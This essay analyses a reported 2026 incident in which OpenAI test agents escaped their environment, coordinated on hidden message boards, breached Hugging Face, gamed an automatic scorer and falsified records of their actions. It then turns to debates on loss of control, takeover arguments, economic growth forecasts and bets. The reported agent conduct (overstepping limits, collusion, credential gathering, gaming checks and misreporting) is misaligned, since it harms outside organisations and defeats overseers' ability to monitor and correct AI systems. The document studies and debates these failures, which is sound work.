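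Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through software that uses AI to detect suspicious activity. Its staff closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets but had not tampered with the public models. The company didn't yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, after the agents had also gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

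Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. In early July, heavy agent activity crashed the shared service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the first board. The people leading that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and the agents had a new board by 8 July.

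OpenAI also had software that reads the reasoning its models write out before they act, but had not turned it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is for the version in use in August, after OpenAI had studied the incident, so the July version might have done worse.

#### What the agents were after

OpenAI's first statement described agents so focused on the test that they stole its answers. METR concluded that the agents' behavior seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a general way to produce the correct answers. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. Much of their later work went into fooling that check. OpenAI's version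 of the scorer didn't include it, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and passed.

The investigators had limited access and spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI excluded the earlier training incidents and the later attack on its own network from the inquiry, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes criticism of these limits. METR took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and it says it disclosed any removal that was important to its conclusions. A model's written reasoning is good evidence about its motives, but it may not always reflect what drives the model's behaviour.

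#### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI locked away the internal research model that had led the attack. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to its later statement *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it trains or tests that model with access to tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

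### Other incidents

Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79 OpenAI agents covert cooperation* notes that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, more cases emerged from OpenAI, whose agents had used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, attacked a public software repository and tried to upload malicious programs to it. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI disclosed six further cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour when it announced a new system for reporting them.

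Similar breaches at two companies are hard to blame on one badly configured test. But nobody can estimate from them how often agents misbehave, because companies have published the cases they noticed but not the number of times agents stayed within their limits.

### Misaligned agents or poor security

In *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists reasons to play the events down, including that OpenAI may have botched the test environment and that AI systems have cheated on tests for years. He still thinks the events show a misaligned AI going rogue, and that anyone who sees less than that is missing the point. OpenAI told the agents to solve the tasks and presumably didn't think to tell them to leave other companies alone, but in his view an agent that needs such an instruction is already misaligned.

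The transcripts mostly support him, because many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another stopped because it did not want to harm real infrastructure, but resumed when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. Some refused, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. The models could evidently tell that the attack was wrong, but this did not reliably keep them from taking part.

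OpenAI's account of the causes also resembles what people who fear loss of control had predicted, because agents developed two behaviours that nobody had asked for. During one training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly cheated by searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools, and the training then rewarded this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased, and OpenAI thinks this grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together.

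Kapoor and Narayanan agree that there was an alignment failure but consider the incidents "primarily a security story". In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they say that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They want the law to make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do. They also want research into better controls, tools that make existing methods easy to use, and changes within companies so that staff use them. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, goes further in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, calling the "rogue" story convenient for OpenAI.

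Good evidence also supports the security reading. OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. The company already had these measures, but the result comes from its own test, designed after the incident. Even a reduction this large may leave many attempts when companies run very large numbers of agents. To use invented numbers, if safeguards cut the share of agents that would attempt a break-in from one in 100 to one in 10,000, a company running ten million agents would still have 1,000 attempts. One agent can also involve many others, as in July, when one agent's message board drew in more than 50 others within a few hours.

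Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to defend against specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, instead of treating every rogue agent as a potential catastrophe. This gives people something definite to do, but a persistent agent can look for a route that nobody has thought to guard. When OpenAI blocked one way into its systems in early July, the agents soon found others.

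Hugging Face's response to the attack gives some support to their emphasis on resilience. When its staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on its own computers. Restricting advanced AI to a few providers might therefore have left the company worse defended.

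#### What Kapoor and Narayanan changed their minds about

In 2025, they claimed in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people could keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They now write that controlling agents is an unsolved problem, and that control will keep pace with capabilities only if companies and governments invest enough in it. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking, and paid too little attention to what could go wrong while companies were developing and testing a model.

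The last admission does the most damage to their original argument, which relied on people having many chances to intervene between a model's invention and its widespread use. The model that led the July attack harmed another company even though it was never meant for release.

They think the incidents support another of their predictions, that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still fairly harmless. The agents were bad at hiding their tracks, caused limited damage and provoked a fierce public reaction. This reading is reasonable, but people can only learn from the incidents they discover, and they would miss an agent that hid its activity well. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their actions because they expected the scorer to read those records. About 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

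#### Accidents without a villain

The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) echoes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used "normal accident" for a failure that people should expect from a complex system whose parts interact in ways its operators cannot follow. On this view, the crash in early July and the message board could each have looked like a minor fault to whoever saw it. Blaming carelessness is then too optimistic, because careful companies would have such accidents too, though less often.

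In *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*, Azhar (2026) compares the incidents with a worm that a graduate student released in 1988. It copied itself from computer to computer and within a day had infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm had no intentions, so whether AI agents have real intentions does not settle how much damage they can do. The worm also led to the creation of a computer emergency response team, the kind of adaptation that supporters of the normal technology view expect.

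The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan is unmoved by the incidents. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, he compares extinction from AI to an alien invasion, which people know from films and have no reason to plan for. He says biological warfare and nuclear war are dangers that people understand and that already exist. The comparison with an alien invasion is too strong after July, because investigators have read the transcripts of hundreds of AI agents attacking a company that no human had told them to attack, and there is no similar evidence of aliens.

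### Acemoglu and Gans on distorted intelligence

Daron Acemoglu objects to calling the agents' behaviour a sign of approaching superintelligence. In the posts that Gans collected, he points out that plants and insects also pursue goals largely on their own. He suspects AI companies are producing distorted intelligence because they train models to satisfy measures that can never fully describe what people want. This would produce "a brittle house of cards" that malfunctions more as people demand more of it.

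Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replies that this is an old worry under a new name. Bostrom's paperclip machine also does what its makers literally specified, and it is dangerous because it does so very capably. A system could therefore be both superintelligent and distorted.

Gans is right that the two are compatible, but they lead to different forecasts, because a system that breaks down under pressure is less of a threat than one that competently pursues the wrong goal. The July agents did some of both. Hundreds of them wasted days trying to fool a check that did not exist, but in the process they found previously unknown weaknesses in software that two companies relied on.

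The two economists also disagree about what to do. Acemoglu would confine AI to safe uses and treat it more like a laboratory pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans thinks such restrictions would have prevented most of the ways people now use AI and would leave experimentation to a few organisations. He would deal with problems as they appear, just as societies have learned to manage flawed people.

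OpenAI wrongly thought it had contained its agents, so Acemoglu's policy would need much better containment than the leading companies had in July. Gans's policy works for damage that people can repair, as Hugging Face did, but not for irreversible mistakes. His comparison of AI agents with people is weaker, because a dishonest employee cannot recruit 700 colleagues in a few days.

Acemoglu also asks whose aims AI should follow, a question that better security would not answer. He argues that the interests of AI company leaders differ from those of American workers and people in poorer countries. Gans agrees that somebody always chooses what a model learns to pursue, and that the public may not notice the biases this introduces. An AI system could stay fully under its owner's control while most people have no say in what it does.

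### From a breach to disempowerment

Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, divides loss of control into three grades: deviation, bounded and strict. A distinction like this is needed because people use "loss of control" both for an agent that leaves its test environment and for a world in which humans can never regain control from machines. In the July incident, OpenAI failed to control its agents for at least 11 days, mainly because the people who could have stopped them did not know what was happening, but those people could stop the tests once they knew.

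The incidents most clearly support the early steps of Carlsmith's argument, which concern whether companies will build agents that plan. The July agents divided up work and gave one another assignments. In 9 of 30 agent records that METR chose at random, the agent had taken on work that traced back to a single coordinator. The July agents still fell well short of the understanding of power that Carlsmith's definition requires.

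The incidents are also a small, real example of instrumental convergence. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to gather credentials and access that might be useful to the group. Their final goal was only to pass a test, but it led them to seek much more access to computers than their developers had intended.

The evidence is more mixed on Carlsmith's third premise, that safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. The premise is supported by the fact that OpenAI unintentionally trained dangerous habits into its model, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was more than a research prototype, also had a smaller part in the attack. But ordinary product safeguards brought a hundredfold improvement, which suggests that a much safer agent need not be much harder to build.

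The fourth premise requires more than a trillion dollars of damage, and no incident in 2026 came close. Smaller failures are useful as warnings only if people act on them. OpenAI's pauses and new monitoring rules suggest that companies can learn from such failures, but the signals it missed between May and July show how easily they can fail to do so.

The incidents provide almost no evidence about the fifth premise, that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power. To achieve this, agents would have to keep running after people tried to switch them off, on computers that their opponents could not reach. They would also have to resist governments and companies that knew about them, and gain lasting influence over things such as energy, weapons and money. The July agents relied on computing power that OpenAI supplied, and activity on the board fell sharply as their runs ended. They also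 obstructed one another. One complained on the board that another group was blocking its work and ignoring requests to pause.

The effect on an overall estimate depends heavily on this step. Someone who starts with Carlsmith's 40 percent for the third premise, and thinks incidents like these were twice as likely if safe agents are hard to build, should raise that estimate to 57 percent. If this person treats the first two premises as settled and keeps Carlsmith's other figures, the total risk rises from about 10 percent to 14. Someone who otherwise agrees but puts the fifth premise at 4 percent instead of 40 would go from about 1 percent to 1.4. The incidents raise both estimates by the same proportion, so the two people still disagree by a factor of ten.

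Carlsmith's final premise, that such a loss of power would be a catastrophe, is a value judgement, so no security incident could test it. The incidents are also weak evidence about gradual disempowerment, which can happen without AI systems disobeying anyone. They are more relevant to Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, in which attacks on computer systems are one of several harms that build up.

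People who fear a takeover can fairly reply that OpenAI contained these agents partly because they had narrow aims and were clumsy, and that neither limit is certain to last. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the Hugging Face breach as one documented indication on a scale of warning levels that runs from normal operation to a fundamental compromise of control. The institute ran two exercises in 2025 simulating a loss of control at a leading AI company, and found that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

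More informative investigations could narrow the disagreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to establish, after serious incidents, whether agents tried to deceive people, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies would work. METR also wants to know whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances. For the fifth premise, it would be most useful to know what the agents would have done if they had noticed OpenAI trying to shut them down.

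## What forecasters and markets expect, and how they have fared

Neither explosive growth nor a permanent loss of control over AI has happened yet, so planning for either relies on forecasts. Researchers have collected forecasts from economists, AI specialists and people with good forecasting records. Bets and financial markets also reflect the expectations of people who lose money if they are wrong.

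### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked five groups what AI would do to the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Each respondent read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

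- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI does better than people at most mental and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

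A capability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The descriptions leave out adoption, so respondents had to judge how fast firms would use such systems. On average, economists put the probability of slow progress at 39 percent, moderate progress at 47 percent and rapid progress at 14 percent. Superforecasters put rapid progress at 13 percent, and the public put it at 18 percent.

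Respondents then forecast economic growth, first overall and then assuming each scenario came true. The table gives the median forecasts of yearly growth, combining the two groups of AI specialists as Karger and colleagues mostly do.

| Group | Overall, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | Rapid progress, 2025–2029 | Rapid progress, 2045–2049 | 80% interval for rapid progress, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
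| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3 to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5 to 7.1% |

The overall forecasts are close to recent growth, though higher than most official ones. Even with rapid progress, the median economist expects growth that the United States has seen before, as between 1951 and 1973, when it averaged about 4 percent. The extra percentage point would still make the economy worth $54.7 trillion by 2050, compared with $43.7 trillion in the overall forecast.

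The intervals matter at least as much as the medians. The median economist thinks rapid AI progress could plausibly lead to annual growth of either 1 percent, at which an economy takes 70 years to double, or 7 percent, at which it takes ten.

Economists expect a larger change in work. If AI progresses rapidly, their median forecast is that the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one will fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Unemployment rises only to 6 percent in the same forecast, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

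These growth forecasts are low even by the standards of people who doubt explosive growth. Moll and Imas take 4 to 5 percent as their baseline, which is more than the median economist expects from rapid progress. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth reaches 18 percent once machines can do everything. The rapid scenario does not meet that condition, because AI outperforms people at "most" tasks and the rest could still be bottlenecks.

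*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey, lists the reasons economists gave for not forecasting faster growth. They pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity, and to an ageing population, trade wars and falling immigration. They also said that power stations and data centres take years to build, and several added that no developed country has ever sustained double-digit growth. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

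The summary's description of the participants as "leading economists" is generous, because only two of the 69 came from the list of well-known economists that Karger and colleagues had drawn up. The sample was also younger and more European than the group they had invited, though weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference. A more serious worry is that the survey prominently displayed past growth rates, which may have pulled forecasts towards them.

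### Pace or effects

In October 2025, Tom Cunningham compiled published forecasts of AI's effect on growth. Almost all economists and official institutions expected less than 3 percent a year, while AI insiders expected much more, in some cases 30 percent. He concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, the two groups would forecast similar growth if they agreed on how capable AI would become.

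Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance, a measure of spread, in economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030:

- 78.7 percent comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario.
- 16.1 percent comes from economists disagreeing about growth within the same scenario.
- 4.9 percent comes from each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen.
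- 0.3 percent comes from economists disagreeing about which scenario will happen.

Only the second and fourth items measure disagreement between people, and the second is more than 50 times as large as the fourth. Economists therefore disagree far more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. A February 2026 survey of another panel is consistent with this, since that panel thought rapid progress more likely but forecast similar growth.

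But the result depends on whom the researchers asked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two economists both expect 2 percent growth without rapid progress and 3 percent with it. If one gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other 30 percent, their overall forecasts are 2.1 and 2.3 percent, so their disagreement about pace hardly matters. If both instead expected 30 percent growth with rapid progress, the same disagreement would give forecasts of 4.8 and 10.4 percent. Most economists expect modest effects in every scenario, so their views on pace have little effect on their forecasts, but such views would matter much more among people who expect rapid progress to cause explosive growth.

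The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one respondent might imagine AI that just meets the description while another imagines superintelligence. Their different growth forecasts would then count as disagreement about economics, even though they were picturing different AI systems. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because most respondents described similar capabilities in their written answers. They also accept that they may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations. Their finding is convincing as it applies to economists, but it doesn't refute Cunningham's explanation of the gap between economists and the boldest AI insiders.

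### The bet on 15 percent growth

Some of the people in this dispute have bet money on it. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out terms that five people agreed to in August on the social network X. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll and Andrew Ho bet against them, with stakes of $40,000 and $200,000 respectively.

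The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Measuring from the earlier peak means that recovery from a recession doesn't count. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 105 in a year, it would have grown almost 17 percent but be only 5 percent above its earlier peak. The bettors also agreed to count only human beings as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

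At odds of 4 to 1, MacAskill gains $40,000 if he wins and loses $10,000 if he doesn't. On average, he makes money only if the chance of fast growth is above 20 percent, and Moll only if it is below. This break-even chance need not be anyone's estimate. It may also be inexact, because the bettors adjust the stakes for inflation but not for wealth, and $40,000 would mean less to people in a much richer country. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. No third party holds the money, so payment depends on the bettors' honour.

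Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and important and sides with Moll. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) described the bet differently in November, giving Moll's stake as $80,000 and adding the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on one side and Robin Hanson on the other. The August terms don't mention Patel or Hanson, so both men may have joined later.

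MacAskill could win without contradicting the survey. Four years of 2.5 percent growth and one of 15 percent average 4.9 percent, well inside the economists' interval for rapid progress. But someone who expects a lasting transformation should expect more than one year of 15 percent growth.

In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a longer bet, which runs to the end of 2044. Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity and the internet did. Karnofsky expects dramatic change but doesn't know whether it will be good or bad, so he can win $5,000 either way. Caplan will judge the outcome himself.

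### Forecasts of extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity's survival, described in its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Both groups thought AI was several times more likely to cause a lesser catastrophe, killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

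The institute had hoped that the two groups would persuade each other, and it offered prizes for clear explanations and for predicting what the other group would say. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post from the time, reports that the groups did not converge. In an example from Asterisk, the median superforecaster initially gave a 5 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 25 percent. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent and the experts' median had not changed.

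Perhaps people had too little time, since they had to answer dozens of questions. The institute therefore brought together 22 people who were either concerned or sceptical about AI. Over two months they spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts still did not converge.

Asterisk's explanation is that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people reasonably keep most of their initial beliefs. For example, the same economic model can produce ordinary or explosive growth, depending on assumptions that nobody can yet check. If both groups in the tournament had seen evidence that was twice as likely if explosive growth was coming as if it was not, the experts should have moved from 25 to 40 percent and the superforecasters from 2.5 to about 5 percent. The superforecasters would have needed evidence 26 times as likely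 to reach 40 percent.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied the same dispute by using language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about extinction seldom disagreed about present facts or values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree on what current AI can do and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree on how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. This is mildly encouraging, because evidence can change forecasts more easily than values. But podcast guests are an unusual group, and about three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise that the language models had to supply.

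#### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from 339 people in research, industry and policy. The average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23 percent chance and slow progress 28 percent. These figures need careful reading, because panellists were asked how the panel itself would judge the world in 2030. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised its report after critics found that it had misdescribed the answers.

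The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on answers from May and June 2026, reports that its panel of experts and superforecasters considers a major, deadly event driven by AI more likely than not by 2050. Someone can believe this and still put the probability of extinction well below 1 percent, since nearly all disasters leave most people alive.

### The reference-class problem

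An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down by counting the fires among thousands of similar houses. Nobody can do this for extinction from AI, so a forecaster has to decide which past cases are similar enough, and that decision can determine the estimate.

An old rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates a probability from a short record. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the chance of it happening next time is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). The table applies this rule to whether AI will wipe out humanity, using rough, invented counts.

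| What AI is compared with | Cases | Extinctions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important inventions | 10,000 | 0 | 0.01% |
| General-purpose technologies | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
| Meetings between modern humans and other human species | 4 | 4 | 83% |

Each comparison has some basis, because AI is an invention, is probably a general-purpose technology, and might become a more capable rival. Researchers disagree about how far modern humans caused the other species to disappear, so the third comparison is open to dispute. The zeros in the first two rows are less reassuring than they look, because nobody would be here to record an earlier invention that had killed everyone.

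Some people conclude that nobody should use such probabilities at all. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these estimates are too unreliable to inform policy. The newsletter Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and says that staff at AI companies who put it at 10 percent or more are guessing. In *14-Year-Old Forecaster Challenges My P(Doom)*, Eli Goldfine, a teenager known for his work on prediction markets, raises the same objection, telling Shapira that he sees no reference class even remotely like AI. Shapira, whose estimate is 50 percent, answers that people could say that about anything.

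Shapira's answer is inadequate because house fires and elections have much better reference classes than extinction does. Goldfine is right that nobody can justify a precise figure, but a rough one may be good enough, depending on the decision. For example, a monitoring rule that removed one hundredth of the extinction risk would save, on average, about 300,000 of the eight billion people alive if the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is right, and 2.4 million if the experts' 3 percent is right. A government willing to spend a few billion dollars to save 300,000 lives doesn't need to know which estimate is better.

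If a 20-year ban on advanced AI were worthwhile only when the risk was above 1 percent, the experts' estimate would support it and the superforecasters' would not. The estimates are too unreliable to settle the matter in this case. But an official who rejects the ban for that reason is still acting as though the risk were below 1 percent, even without naming a number.

### How the forecasts have fared

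The 2022 tournament included short-term questions so that researchers could check participants' accuracy. By mid-2025 they knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions, which covered subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

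Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the advances in AI that then happened, and experts 24.6 percent. The superforecasters gave 2.3 percent to a gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad, which was one of their worst misses. However, these averages favor enthusiasts because they include only advances that happened, so someone who called every advance certain would have scored 100 percent. A fair test would also count expected advances that did not happen.

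Newer panels have made similar mistakes. In 2025, the median expert in the survey by Murphy and colleagues expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. In September 2026, the news site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the hardest tier. The experts also gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI said the same month that one of its models had solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations. If the proof holds up, this happened about a year after the survey, though many experts had thought it might take 15 years.

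The AI Futures Project later compared its scenario *AI 2027* with events and found that the world was moving more slowly than the scenario had described. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, still expects superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, his opponent in the debate, puts the chance at about 20 percent and expects full automation around 2040.

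The size of a mistake matters as well as its direction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that events ran at two thirds of the scenario's pace. A milestone the scenario placed two years after publication would arrive a year late, whereas someone who had expected it in 2050 would be wrong by more than 20 years. So far, people who expected rapid gains on benchmarks have been closer to the truth than the panels. It is still unclear who is right about superintelligence, because a slower trend might reach it late or not at all. Erdil made predictions that are easier to check. He expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots will fold laundry at about human speed.

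#### From capability to extinction

The experts were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, but that is only a limited reason to trust their 3 percent estimate of extinction risk over the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. An extinction forecast depends on at least two probabilities, that very powerful AI arrives and that it then kills everyone, and benchmark results are mainly evidence about the first.

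Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38 percent by giving powerful AI a 40 percent chance of arriving this century and extinction a 0.95 percent chance if it did. After the surprises of 2025 and 2026, this person might raise the chance of arrival to 90 percent, which would bring the total to 0.86 percent, still less than a third of the experts' estimate. Even certainty that powerful AI was coming would raise it only to 0.95 percent. Most of the gap would have to come from the chance of extinction if powerful AI arrives, and no forecaster has a track record on that question.

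The two parts are partly linked, because AI that arrives sooner leaves less time to prepare. A superforecaster who was badly wrong about pace therefore has some reason to raise the second figure too. How much to raise it depends on whether AI systems resist control and how well people respond, and skill at predicting test scores is weak evidence of skill at judging either.

### Interest rates and investment

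People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today. If most people expected explosive growth, they would save less and borrow more, which would push up interest rates. A simple version of the standard economic formula is

real interest rate ≈ *ρ* + *θ* × *g* + *m*

Here *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is the growth they expect in spending per person, and *θ* describes how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them as they get richer. The last term, *m*, is the yearly chance of extinction, which raises interest rates because savings are useless to people who won't live to spend them. If *ρ* is 1 percent, *θ* is 1 and extinction is impossible, growth of 2 percent implies an interest rate 3 percentage points above inflation, and growth of 15 percent implies a rate 16 points above it.

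Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. In their view, either markets were right that transformative AI was unlikely for decades, or they were badly wrong and people could profit by betting that rates would rise. Tyler Cowen similarly asks people who fear disaster why they don't short the market (bet that share prices will fall). Shapira discusses this challenge in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* and titles the part on interest rates "Where Cowen Has Me".

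Investment suggests the opposite. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the combined spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They invested $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026 was $755 billion, or 2.4 percent of US output, compared with about 1.5 percent at the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Firms investing this much could go bankrupt if their profits didn't grow to match.

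Wachter and Wachter estimate that total investment will reach $1.09 trillion in 2027. They conclude that productivity in the AI sector must rise by a factor of about 2.7 for the last dollar of that investment to break even. This rise alone would add 5 percentage points to US output by 2030, or a little over 1 point a year, already far more than Acemoglu's estimate. They then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. With more jumps, the gain by 2030 could reach 58 points, or about 12 percent a year.

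The lower figure is the better evidence because it is tied more closely to what firms are spending and say they will spend, but it depends on the estimate for 2027, for which none of the five firms had issued formal guidance. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent to represent great uncertainty and to match the range of industry forecasts, so the higher figure does not show what investors believe. Firms can also all make the same mistake. Building data centres adds to growth now, even if nobody later finds a profitable use for them. According to a headline on the EconoTimes site, AI-related investment contributed 1.39 percentage points to US growth in the year to September 2026.

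The same model offers a third explanation for low interest rates. When the future is very uncertain, people want some savings that are safe whatever happens, and this demand holds down the interest on safe loans. In the model, expected long-run growth rises to about 7 percent a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand for owning shares rises by about 3 points. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not regard explosive growth as nearly certain, but weaker evidence that they think it very unlikely.

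Extinction risk is even harder to detect in market prices. According to the formula, a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years would raise interest rates by only about one percentage point, which government borrowing or a change in people's saving could easily hide. Faster growth would also raise rates, so even a clear rise could mean that investors had become either more hopeful or more afraid.

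Market prices normally reflect what people know because people can profit from being right, but those who expect extinction cannot easily do so. Short sellers make money only if prices fall while there is still time to collect and spend it. Shares could keep rising until the catastrophe, especially if AI companies were making large profits. Borrowing for 30 years and spending the money now would work better, but lenders limit how much people can borrow against future income. The borrower would also have to make payments for as long as the world went on, and if it ended, their only gain would be having spent the money beforehand.

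## Whether the framings can be held together

Forecasts and market prices don't rule out any of the three framings, and some people use all three at once. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, classify AI as a general-purpose technology like the steam engine. They also think an economy run by AI could grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, and they calculate how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for that growth. The "p(doom)" in their title is an informal term for the probability that AI wipes out humanity.

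### Where the claims conflict

A person can believe that AI is a general-purpose technology and also an existential risk, just as a surgeon can call an operation routine and still warn that patients occasionally die from it. But the probabilities they assign must be consistent. Someone who thinks there is a 2 percent chance that anybody will build AI capable of seizing power this century cannot consistently hold that there is a 5 percent chance that AI will be built and seize power this century.

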